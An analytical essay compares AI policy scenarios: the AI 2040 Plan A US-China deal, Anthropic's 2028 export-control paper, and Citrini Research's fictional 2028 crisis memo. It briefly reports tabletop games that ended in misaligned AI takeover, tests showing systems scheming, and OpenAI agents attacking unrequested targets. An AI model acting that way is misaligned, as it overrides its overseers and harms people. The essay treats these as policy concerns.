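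These numbers are invented, and a domestic law might also make the larger deal easier to reach. But someone could accept every estimate in the scenario and still reasonably work for something else. "AI 2040: Plan A" allows for this by listing smaller steps, including chip tracking, whistleblower protections, and a cap on the share of computing power that companies use for research.

### What the authors disclosed

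Labeling the scenario as a recommendation led readers to treat it as one. When it came out, Axios reported it as a call for a "verified slowdown", and critics have mostly debated whether the plan is wise. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* treats it as a "normative plan" and separates the ways the plan might fail by its own standards from the things the critic personally values that it might destroy. Discussion of AI 2027 was rarely this clear, because readers disagreed about whether it recommended anything.

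The 2040 in "AI 2040" is the date of superintelligence if governments follow the advice, whereas the 2027 in "AI 2027" was the authors' modal year for what would happen anyway. Someone who sees only the titles could conclude that the team had moved its forecast thirteen years later.

*AI 2040: Plan A* also describes four alternatives to its own plan, which it presents as the options open to an American president around 2029. In Plan D the United States races ahead, and in Plan C it slows by a few months while keeping its lead. Plan B adds measures to hold China back, from strict export controls to sabotage or even military strikes. Plan S shuts down advanced AI development. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the authors as saying that Plan S makes more sense if a ban would be stable and more capable AI would not help much with safety, and Plan A if the deal is fragile and more capable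 AI is both safe and useful.

This gives readers a way to disagree with the recommendation, which most advocacy scenarios don't do. But the alternatives got much less work. One author admitted in the online discussion that the shorter scenarios have less detail and trail off without a definite outcome, so readers can't compare Plan A with an equally finished Plan S. The list also leaves out some options. Kokotajlo pointed out that it has no plan in which America acts alone and hopes China follows, although the order of events he now prefers starts in much the same way. A commenter on the launch post noticed that the government never takes over the AI companies, a step that has legal precedents and would appeal to politicians.

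Alexander contributed less writing to Plan A than he had to AI 2027. He says that he and the team decided not to list him as a co-author for that reason, and because he wanted to discuss the plan freely "with less PR blowback". Leaving him off the list does little harm, since the essay in which he praises the plan also states his involvement and says that the opinions are his alone. Still, people who have seen only the list of authors might take his essay for an outside endorsement.

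He also reports that the team moved its account of what happens after superintelligence, including how to auction galaxies, out of the main text because it feared that Washington policymakers would find it too strange. It is still public, in an epilogue and a supplement. There is a fair case for the move, since officials can judge a treaty on chip inspections without a view on galaxies. But the team made it for persuasion, and a busy official who reads only the main text may learn less about where the authors hope the plan leads. An author gave a similar reason for saying little about human genetic or technological enhancement, which some readers consider the best use of a long pause. He thought it less important than they did, but was also reluctant to raise a subject that would anger people.

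The editing may not have achieved its aim. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader doubted that the document would persuade policymakers while it still mentioned acausal trade, a philosophical idea about cooperating with agents one can never contact. Kokotajlo said that many people were "freaked out" by the ending, and he was torn between wishing he had left it out and thinking readers ought to confront it.

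Most people will never read *AI 2040: Plan A* to the end. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi expects readers to condense it to a few sentences, such as that AI should slow down and that this requires a deal with China. Such summaries easily leave out its assumptions and odds. Kokotajlo is most frustrated by the misreading that the plan creates a global regulator. Under the plan, each country regulates its own companies, and the authors designed it partly to stop anyone from concentrating power.

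### A cheaper way to build superintelligence

The inspections in Plan A cover large data centres, but some critics fear that researchers will discover a method so efficient that superhuman AI can run on modest hardware that inspectors wouldn't reach. One commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research, which is almost the opposite of total transparency.

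The authors replied that they do try to slow progress on algorithms. Under the plan, companies have to publish their methods, so competitors can copy them at once and nobody gains much by investing in new ones. Governments can also forbid dangerous techniques. Secrecy would be risky too, because if only the US and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, either could use it without the other noticing.

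Publication may slow AI progress less than the authors first suggested, because researchers like to publish and a company that lets them may attract better ones. According to a comment in the same discussion, Romeo Dean found this point compelling on a podcast and agreed that regulation would have to do most of the slowing.

Another reply, under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, was that sudden breakthroughs that work with far less computing power are historically rare. Its writer would worry more if someone showed that Plan A greatly increased the effort to find them. The scenario itself gives some reason to think it would, because it puts vast numbers of expert-level AI systems to work on alignment for years, and one of its authors has acknowledged that solving alignment will probably produce better algorithms as a side effect. Human monitors and other AI systems would watch this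 research, but the past rate of breakthroughs is a poor guide to a decade with so many more researchers.

### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson gives the most detailed criticism of the deal's durability in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares Plan A to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. The deal restrains AI software while the world's computing power keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, he argues, an intelligence explosion would be much faster than if there had never been a deal.

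The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Davidson cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the computing power makes the explosion about five times as fast, while Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his guess was about three times. The table applies both figures to an explosion that would have taken a year without the build-up.

| When the deal collapses | Growth in computing power | At 5 times faster per tenfold increase | At 3 times faster per tenfold increase |
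|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | About two weeks | About six weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | About 14 hours | About four and a half days |

Davidson's worry applies even on the slower estimate. Plan A anticipates the problem and proposes mutually assured compute destruction as the answer. Davidson doubts that this would work, because a country might take days to detect cheating and days more to destroy the cheater's data centres, by which time the explosion could be over. His greatest doubt is whether the other country would carry out the threat at all.

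Suppose the United States cheats in 2040. In the scenario, it has about 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Both also keep some chips in storage that the other side can't destroy, and the United States has ten times as much computing power in storage as China. If China destroys America's data centres and America retaliates, China goes from having a little over half of America's computing power to having a tenth. The threat would also extend to chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy, so carrying it out would ruin China and leave it further behind. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would here discourage the cheated country from acting.

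Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the threat was a fail-safe, and that the plan could proceed without it but would be riskier. He also thought that countries might well fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway if they feared a secret race. That would give a country tempted to cheat some reason to hesitate, but it does little to show that the attack would come within days. A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, is more hopeful about the later years, predicting that the deal will become more stable as AI improves enforcement and reliable lie detection makes cheating harder to hide. Even if that is right, the early 2030s would still be dangerous.

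Davidson would begin the other way round, by banning new chip factories and improving software slowly. He thinks governments could easily switch to adding chips later if his approach went badly, but would struggle to destroy existing chips. He concedes that his version has a serious drawback, since developers would probably have to use smaller models whose reasoning people can't read. He is unsure which approach is safer, and calls himself sympathetic to Plan A overall.

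Another commenter wanted to go further and dismantle the chip industry, arguing that rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years if the deal failed. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but it would make a secret project more dangerous. If the legal stock of chips grows 100-fold, a hidden 1.5% of the original stock shrinks to about 0.015% of the total. If governments destroy most of the legal stock, the same hidden chips may be the most powerful collection in the world. Growth in the legal stock therefore makes cheating less useful while the deal lasts, but it also makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. The choice between the plans depends largely on whether one fears cheating or collapse more.

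Davidson also thinks Plan A strengthens China, and that a Chinese victory after a collapse would probably produce a global dictatorship. Kokotajlo responds to such worries by saying that the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout. It does, but the lead falls from ten to one before the deal to less than two to one in 2040. Davidson still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

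### Can a plan be written so that it passes?

Scenario scrutiny changed Plan A. The team wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before AI could outperform the best programmers, but then realised that a robust agreement needed inspection technology that largely didn't exist. So it added a crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. According to the AI Futures Project, this also changed which policies it wanted governments to pursue immediately.

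The episode also shows how a writer can make a plan succeed in a scenario. The authors found an obstacle and removed it by having America make another wise decision a few years earlier. Since they had stipulated that America was wise, they could do this as often as they liked. Nearly any plan would succeed on these terms, so its success in the story would show little about the plan. Readers can learn more from the number and difficulty of the decisions that the writer had to add.

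A recommendation can reasonably assume that its recipient will follow it, but Plan A also assumes that the president can keep Congress, the courts, the companies and voters on his side through several elections. One commenter on the method made a related point, that every scenario implicitly decides who has authority and who can overrule them. Another thought the equilibrium test was useless for leaders who act on ego or whim. Kokotajlo replied that he uses the test only as a check, and that a plan may rely on a leader acting against his country's interests if its author argues that he probably will. By that standard, Plan A needs an argument that American politics would support the plan for a decade. Its case for trustworthy AI advisers is a start, but it relies on technology that doesn't exist yet.

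A plan is harder to test when it depends on other people's decisions. The team has run about ten tabletop games that begin with the United States and China having informally agreed to something like Plan A. Kokotajlo said these went much better on average than roughly 90 games without that assumption. The difference shows how much the agreement matters, but not how likely it is. Some of the ten games still ended badly. In roughly two of them, the players limited computing power without making research transparent, so they learned little about alignment. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another game the AI was safe, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi. Ten games are too few to check Kokotajlo's 15% estimate. If each game had a 15% chance of ending in disaster, three or more of the ten would still do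 so about 18% of the time.

The commenter whose argument for dismantling the chip industry appears in the AI Futures Project's discussion also wrote a short scenario. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the AI has also become smarter, and they write to the American regulator, which has 200 staff and is busy with complaints about bias, persuasion and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time the regulator contacts its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the technique. Months later, tests suggest that the new systems are scheming more. The president, who also has to give a speech about the fish, must decide whether to threaten other leaders over one worrying score.

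Every character in this story behaves plausibly, but the plan still fails to control algorithms. The commenter concluded that such regulation would slow progress by no more than a factor of two. His story assumes, as he acknowledged, that AI assistants would not make government agencies much faster or more competent. Neither his story nor "AI 2040: Plan A" can settle whether that assumption is true, but governments could begin to find out by giving their existing AI regulators such assistants and measuring how long the regulators take to act on a warning.

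## Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

*2028* (2026), a policy paper by the AI company Anthropic, urges the United States to pull further ahead of China. Two months after its release, the AI Futures Project recommended a deal with China instead. Anthropic's paper describes two futures for 2028, one in which Washington takes the company's advice and one in which it doesn't. Anthropic released the paper on 14 May, during Donald Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip exports. The timing was deliberate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

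The argument starts from computing power. American companies design the most capable AI chips, and the US government restricts their sale to China. Anthropic thinks these export controls have worked well, and that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones by getting around them. They smuggle in banned chips, or rent them in foreign data centres, which they can do because US law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. They also copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

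Distillation is common in the industry. According to LawAI, a research institute, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that AI companies generally distil one another's models, and a White House official has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of building open models. Anthropic objects to what it calls distillation attacks, in which a laboratory opens many fraudulent accounts to harvest a competitor's outputs. The Decoder reports that in February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 such accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

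### Two futures and three requests

In the American-lead future, policymakers tighten the controls, and by 2028 US models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. An American laboratory releases a much more capable system that year, and China has nothing like it until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, and the United States gains leverage to draw Beijing into cooperation on AI governance and trade.

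In the near-parity scenario, Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months. Beijing uses AI across its economy and armed forces more effectively than the United States does. Chinese military hackers get into more of the world's critical infrastructure, and cheap Chinese systems win customers abroad.

Anthropic ends with three requests to policymakers, each of which corresponds to a difference between the futures.

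| Request | If Washington acts | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Close loopholes in the controls on chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment | The gap in computing power widens | Chinese laboratories train on smuggled, licensed and rented American chips |
| Restrict access to American models and deter distillation attacks | American models are 12–24 months ahead | Chinese models are a few months behind |
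| Promote exports of American AI | American AI underpins the world economy | Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |

The two futures also differ in ways that the requests would barely affect. In the near-parity future, China's success depends heavily on its own programme for spreading AI through its economy, which makes up for slightly weaker models. Tighter controls could leave China with fewer chips to run those models, but they wouldn't determine how readily its factories and ministries adopt them.

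The near-parity future also combines two policies. Anthropic attributes it to both weak enforcement of the present rules and a loosening of them, so readers can't tell how much of the damage would follow if Washington left the rules alone. In model quality, at least, this future is close to the present, since Anthropic estimates that American systems are now "at least several months ahead". The main changes by 2028 are in how much AI matters and how widely China uses it.

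The announcement at the top of the page is more alarming than the scenario, because it describes Chinese firms catching up "and even overtaking America", which they never do in the scenario. Newsbeast's *Η Κίνα σε τροχιά να ξεπεράσει τις ΗΠΑ στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* told Greek readers that Anthropic was warning that China was on course to overtake the United States by 2028. The headline presented a conditional story as a forecast, and Anthropic's own summary contributed to this.

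### What Anthropic declared

Anthropic labels both futures hypothetical and says they illustrate how today's policies can shape 2028. One heading reads "Our policy objective", and the company introduces its requests as ways "to ensure we land in scenario one". This is openly an advocacy scenario, so it doesn't puzzle readers as AI 2027 did by endorsing one vote and disowning what followed it.

Anthropic gives neither scenario a probability, but it separately forecasts that transformative AI, something like a "country of geniuses in a data center", will have arrived by 2028. Financial Express' *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028* fairly reported this as a prediction. Both scenarios assume it, so comparing them offers little to someone who doubts it. Anthropic's confidence in its advice also varies. It writes in the summary that a 12–24 month lead "may be possible", but in the conclusion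 that policymakers' decisions this year "will determine" the future of transformative AI.

Anthropic does not present a third scenario. It discusses the worry that controls will push Chinese laboratories to innovate their way around them, and replies that finding better algorithms also takes computing power, because it requires many experiments. This is a serious argument against one alternative, but Anthropic does not develop that alternative into a scenario.

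Anthropic also does not explain how the requests would affect its own business. It sells access to its models, and in September 2026 NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that Chinese models, often far cheaper, threatened to take market share from Anthropic and OpenAI. Deterring distillation would protect Anthropic's product, promoting American AI abroad would enlarge its market, and tighter chip controls would slow some of its competitors. These benefits don't make the requests wrong, and anyone who knows what Anthropic sells can work out most of them.

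### The policy and the outcome

Whether Washington tightens the controls and whether the United States ends up far ahead are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations. Anthropic describes two of them.

| | United States far ahead | Chinese laboratories near parity |
|---|---|---|
| Washington tightens controls | Anthropic's American-lead future | Controls are tighter but fail |
| Washington doesn't | The lead survives anyway | Anthropic's near-parity future |

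Tighter controls could fail if they spur China to build its own technology, an argument that CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* attributes to opponents of strict controls. As some evidence for this, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* reports that the Chinese company Zhipu relied entirely on domestic chips for its GLM-5 model, which has coding abilities similar to those of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could still be right, since a laboratory can train on Chinese chips and also distil American models. Anthropic also cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

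Enforcement could also fail. NDTV reports that chip rentals in Southeast Asian data centres are hard to stop, and that Beijing can retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American weapons makers need. Neither of Anthropic's scenarios includes retaliation, although it is one of the main reasons a president might hesitate.

The lead could also survive without tighter controls. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* blames the Chinese lag partly on limited capital, and Anthropic itself writes that Chinese laboratories lack the revenue to pay for enough computing power. When the Trump administration was willing to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing avoided them to develop its own industry. If Beijing continued to do so, looser rules would change less than Anthropic fears. But Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of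 supplying American chips "really huge".

Like other paired endings, Anthropic's two scenarios don't show how much the policy changes the odds of each ending. The figures below are invented to illustrate the views of three readers who disagree about the size of that change.

| Reader | Chance of a long American lead with tighter controls | Chance without them | Effect of tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
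| Confident supporter | 80% | 20% | +60 points |
| Lukewarm supporter | 35% | 25% | +10 points |
| Opponent | 30% | 45% | −15 points |

All three readers could accept both of Anthropic's stories as plausible. Even the opponent gives the American-lead future a 30% chance if Washington tightens the controls, and the near-parity future a 55% chance if it doesn't. The stories can explain how controls might produce an American lead, so readers can check each step, but they need other evidence to learn whether the effect is large, small or negative.

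ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about 6–7 months behind the US and would be 13–14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. That larger gap would just reach the bottom of Anthropic's range. But export rules can't stop many of the ways China follows the US, such as reading about promising techniques and picking up ideas at parties, so a ban on distillation would widen the gap by less than the full seven months.

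Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at 12–24 months, but its figures on computing power allow a rough check. It cites a study estimating that, with stronger restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Suppose the computing power behind the best models grows fourfold each year. A country with an eleventh as much would then be about 21 months behind, because elevenfold growth would take about 1.73 years. This is within Anthropic's range, but it assumes that Chinese laboratories learn nothing from American ones and don't pool their chips. A lead of nearly two years therefore seems to require almost everything Anthropic asks for to work.

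Two possibilities don't fit the table. The countries could reach an agreement, as in Plan A, or the United States could stay ahead but lose control of its own AI, as in the race ending of AI 2027. In Anthropic's American-lead future, the most capable systems do what democracies want throughout.

### Jeffrey Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* about two weeks after the paper came out. He likens the company's certainty to religious dogma and disputes seven assumptions. The religious comparison makes his reply more heated, but several of his objections are strong.

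Ding first objects to the timing, complaining that transformative AI is always two years away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar case in January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, when he expected transformative AI in 2026–2027. He contrasted a "bipolar" world, in which China gets millions of chips, with a "unipolar" one, in which it doesn't. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) reproduces the passage. The timing objection is Ding's weakest point. Anthropic expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with arrival in 2027, and METR's finding that progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed came out months after Ding wrote.

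His objection about adoption is much harder to answer. Anthropic claims a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread through economies slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Even at OpenAI, a team of three engineers building a product entirely with AI-written code spent every Friday for a time cleaning up poor output.

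If the effect on national power is ten years away, the case for tight controls is weaker, because China would have time to build its own chip industry and the controls would give it a reason to. The Brookings case for looser controls likewise depends on superintelligence being far off. A reader of Ding's newsletter replied that Ding barely considers the possibility of very rapid progress. The criticism is fair, and the speed of progress is the main disagreement. Someone who expects AI to automate research soon, and institutions to adapt much faster than they did to electricity, has reason to favour tighter controls even if they have considerable drawbacks.

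Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI better than the United States if their models were equally good. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and his research finds that China lags well behind in sharing technology between civilian and military users. If he is right, the near-parity future is less dangerous than Anthropic suggests, because China's advantage in that scenario comes from adoption.

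Ding objects to having only two scenarios because it is "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world. He compares this fear to the earlier hope that the internet would spread democracy. He adds that American and Chinese technologies are already entangled, as when the American company Perplexity let subscribers use a Chinese model. He accepts that AI surveillance is a real concern. He also accepts that Chinese law might give Beijing early access to the software flaws a powerful model finds, but he thinks the law is too ambiguous to be sure.

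On distillation, Ding cites Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, who argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that critics should call the Chinese practices jailbreaking or abuse. Lambert warns that treating all distillation as an attack could hurt American developers more than Chinese ones. The law against "distillation attacks" that Anthropic requests would therefore need a careful definition. Ding also mentions Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over accusations that it pirated books. The settlement may make the company's complaint awkward, but it has no bearing on whether the attacks happened.

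Ding's last objection concerns safety. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing. Ding isn't convinced that a large lead produces safer results, and cites theoretical work in which extra competitors reduce safety under some conditions and improve it under others. He adds that stricter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, whereas Anthropic expects a large lead to make cooperation more likely. Neither offers much evidence, and the scenario in which America leads assumes that Anthropic is right about cooperation.

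Ding writes that, with unlimited time, he would sketch several futures more likely than Anthropic's two. His essay gives good reasons to doubt the paper but no alternative scenarios to compare with it.

### The danger of describing a race

Other critics worry about how telling this story at all could affect China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing towards superintelligence now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. It quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who advised on scenarios by both the UK government and the Centre for Future Generations, as concluding that the idea is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

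Anthropic partly anticipates this. It says the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line and prefers to speak of an ongoing competition, although it goes on to call the contest "in large part a race for compute". Stefan Bauschard raises a related danger in *The Race to What?* (2026), a reply to a later essay by Amodei. He warns that an overwhelming American lead might encourage Beijing to act against Taiwan or American AI projects before the lead becomes permanent, whereas Anthropic imagines such a lead deterring aggression.

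Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and objected that it recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue. Anthropic supports dialogue on safety, and the newspaper is a Chinese state outlet with an interest in looser controls. Chinese engineers' reactions are more informative. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes a DeepSeek researcher who wrote in September that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and gave this as a reason for staying at DeepSeek. His post drew wide support online. He was responding to Anthropic's general stance, and one researcher's motives prove little about China's plans, but the post suggests that arguments written for Washington can strengthen China as a competitor.

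### The case for the paper

Critics partly fault *2028* for not being an exploratory study, although it is a lobbying document. Readers know that an American AI company wrote it and what the company wants from Congress. They can also check its evidence, much of which comes from outside the company. Anthropic cites a federal prosecution over $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models. Just Security, a forum on national security law, reports that Google has documented distillation attempts against its own models.

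The two futures also match the choice Congress faced over whether to tighten the controls. Anthropic had no duty to make its opponents' best case, and it did answer the objection that controls encourage Chinese innovation. Some of its claims can be checked against what happens, such as its forecast of Huawei's output. Readers are also unlikely to mistake the pair for a neutral survey, as they could with the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios.

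This is a convincing answer to anyone who accuses Anthropic of hiding its purpose, but it is less useful to a legislator who wants to know how much the requests would achieve. Even ten percentage points may be worth having if AI is as powerful as Anthropic expects. The legislator would still have to weigh that gain against Chinese retaliation and lost cooperation on safety, and the scenario in which America leads includes neither.

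### Amodei's later essays

After May, Anthropic kept its policy requests but changed what it wanted the lead for. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* backed two bills on chip controls, MATCH and OVERWATCH, and proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and deny them to adversaries. Less naturally aligned countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. This future is more open than the American lead in *2028*, in which China's AI firms sell only to a small group of autocracies.

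In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei was worried that AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack. He also warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. American companies would face those incentives no matter how far behind China was, which weakens the May argument that a large national lead would make developers more careful.

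He proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones where possible. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described this as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". In May, the argument had been that the United States could best pursue cooperation when it was far ahead. Now he wanted to pursue cooperation and export controls at the same time, and he welcomed a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents.

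Bauschard reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. On that reasoning, a lead of 6–7 months allows about half a year for safety work, and a 24-month lead allows two years. ChinaTalk suggests that the limit may be looser. If copying and following American work advances Chinese laboratories by six months, and American companies hold back their new models for an extra six months, the Chinese laboratories lose roughly six months of releases to learn from. The gap might then hardly change. The size of the lead would depend partly on when American companies release their models, a choice that Anthropic could make without waiting for Congress.

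## Citrini Research's memo from a 2028 crisis

Anthropic called its two futures hypothetical, and few readers can have doubted what the company wanted. Three months earlier, in February 2026, Citrini Research, a small American firm that sells investment ideas to subscribers, had used a similar label for a memo that was easier to misunderstand. The memo described an economic collapse as if it had already happened, and share prices fell the next day.

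Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* free on Substack on 22 February 2026. After a short preface, it takes the form of a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak. James van Geelen, the firm's founder, developed the idea with Alap Shah, an investor who also runs an AI company. They call the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface and hope to prepare readers for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely but very bad outcomes.

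### From cheap software to bad mortgages

The story starts with coding tools that improved sharply in late 2025. Companies can now build, or threaten to build, rough copies of the software they rent, so their suppliers have to cut prices. Growth slows at ServiceNow, a real company that sells workplace software, partly because customers who lay off 15% of their staff also cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow then cuts its own staff and spends the savings on AI. Other threatened companies do the same, and the decision makes sense for each one individually.

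In the memo, AI agents shop for consumers by early 2027. They check every delivery app for the lowest fee and look for cheaper insurance every year. They avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. DoorDash's margins almost vanish. American Express collects less in fees, and many of its customers lose their jobs.

Citrini estimates that white-collar workers hold half of American jobs and account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending. In the memo, a product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber, making $45,000, and people like her push down wages in the jobs they move into. Companies with fewer customers buy more AI to protect their margins, which leads to more layoffs. Citrini calls this "a feedback loop with no natural brake".

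Debt then turns the recession into a financial crisis. Private funds have lent heavily to software companies, assuming customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. In September 2027 Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. Some of the money behind such loans belongs to life insurance policyholders, so regulators tighten the rules for insurers, and markets crash in November. By June 2028, people with excellent credit records have started falling behind on their mortgages, and Congress is still arguing about a tax on AI computing to pay for support.

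### What the label covered

Much of the memo makes the preface easy to forget. Citrini invents news headlines and credits them to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times, prints stock tickers beside the names of real companies, and makes up a remark by the chair of the Federal Reserve. Such details tend to make a story seem more likely. At the end, Citrini reminds readers that it is still February 2026 and says it is certain that some of these events won't happen. But it also says it is "equally certain" that machine intelligence will keep accelerating. That is a forecast, so the label doesn't apply to everything in the piece.

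Readers also can't tell from the label how likely the scenario is. Van Geelen later said that he and his colleagues had tried to disprove it and couldn't get comfortable saying there was no chance of it, according to NDTV Profit's *Citrini Founder Shocked His AI Prediction Spurred Stocks Selloff*. That could mean a 1% chance or a 30% chance, and an investor should react to those very differently.

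### Monday 23 February

The S&P 500 turned from a gain to a loss soon after trading opened on Monday and ended the day down about 1%. Financial shares had their worst session since April. A fund that tracks software companies fell 4.8%, and IBM had its worst day in 25 years, according to NDTV Profit's *Citrini Report Author Calls For AI Tax After Scare-Trade Selloff*. *La pequeña empresa que puso a temblar al mercado*, in Chile's Diario Financiero, reported that the Dow Jones index lost 800 points and that four companies named in the memo, DoorDash, American Express, ServiceNow and Mastercard, fell between 4% and 8%.

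Investors had other reasons to sell. Worries about AI had been driving down software, insurance and wealth management shares for weeks, and Anthropic had just released another tool that seemed to threaten existing businesses. The economist Paul Krugman listed further worries in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. The Supreme Court had ruled most of Donald Trump's tariffs illegal, Trump had responded with new ones, the European Union had suspended work on its trade deal with the United States, and people feared an American attack on Iran.

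News coverage varied in how much it blamed the memo, sometimes within one article. NDTV Profit opened by saying that van Geelen had triggered a "stock market meltdown", and only later listed other causes. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggested that this "may have been" the first dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". In FXStreet's *The Citrini report*, the analyst Pablo Piovano noted that people cited the memo as the catalyst, but he thought the deeper cause was that too many investors had made the same bet on AI.

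The best evidence that the memo affected share prices is that several companies named in it fell much further than the market. This isn't conclusive, because software shares had been falling since September and bad news about AI would have hit the same companies anyway. IBM doesn't appear in the memo, so something else probably explains its fall. The shares recovered with the rest of the market on Tuesday. The memo very likely contributed to Monday's losses, but this reporting can't show by how much.

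### Did readers treat it as a forecast?

A story can make a market fall even if nobody mistakes it for a forecast. Suppose investors think a crisis would cut share prices by 38%, and a memo leads them to raise their estimate of its probability by 2.6 percentage points. The market should then fall by about 1% (0.026 × 38%), which is roughly what happened. Investors could have believed the label and still decided that they had underrated a small risk. The recovery on Tuesday suggests that many of them didn't hold that view for long, if they held it at all.

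The press was less careful with the label. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026), published on the Monday, had a headline saying the S&P 500 was "to drop 38%" by June 2028, although the article said only that this "may" happen. In Fortune, Lichtenberg's *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (2026) called the memo a thought exercise and the 2028 crisis hypothetical, but also used the phrases "Citrini forecasts" and "Citrini predicted". People who read only headlines or summaries may never have seen the words in the preface.

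Shah blurred the line further on Tuesday, when he told Bloomberg TV that AI could cut white-collar employment by 5% within 18 months. One NDTV Profit article called this an estimate, while Business Standard's *Citrini report author urges AI tax to cushion job losses* wrote that he had "sketched out a scenario". If it was an estimate, it was much milder than the memo. Citrini puts half of all workers in white-collar jobs, so a 5% cut would remove about 2.5% of jobs. Even if none of those people found other work, unemployment would rise from 4.28% to just under 7% by August 2027. The memo's 10.2% comes ten months later, so the two figures are compatible, but most of the increase would have to happen in those ten months.

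### Citadel Securities' rebuttal

On 24 February 2026 the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply by its strategist Frank Flight, *2026 global intelligence crisis*. Flight started with current data showing that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year and that the share of Americans using generative AI at work every day was stable. These figures count against the memo's early layoffs and two-year timetable. They are less informative about what would happen if adoption did speed up, and Citrini had conceded that its feedback loops had not yet begun.

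Flight next argued that the loop does have a brake. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power, which would push up its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. The strength of this brake depends on the starting price. In the memo, an AI agent does the work of the $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. Computing could become 75 times as expensive before the manager was cheaper. Flight's argument is therefore strongest against the $200 figure, which Citrini assumed.

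The most important disagreement between Citrini and Citadel Securities is about what happens to the money companies save on wages. Citrini describes a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million, half of which goes to AI suppliers and half of which the company keeps. If the workers would have spent 90% of that money, the suppliers and the company's owners must spend or invest $27 million of it to keep total spending from falling. Citadel Securities expects them to spend or invest a good deal, and adds that falling prices would let everyone else buy more with their income. Citrini assumes that most of the money stops circulating, and coined the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches the wider economy.

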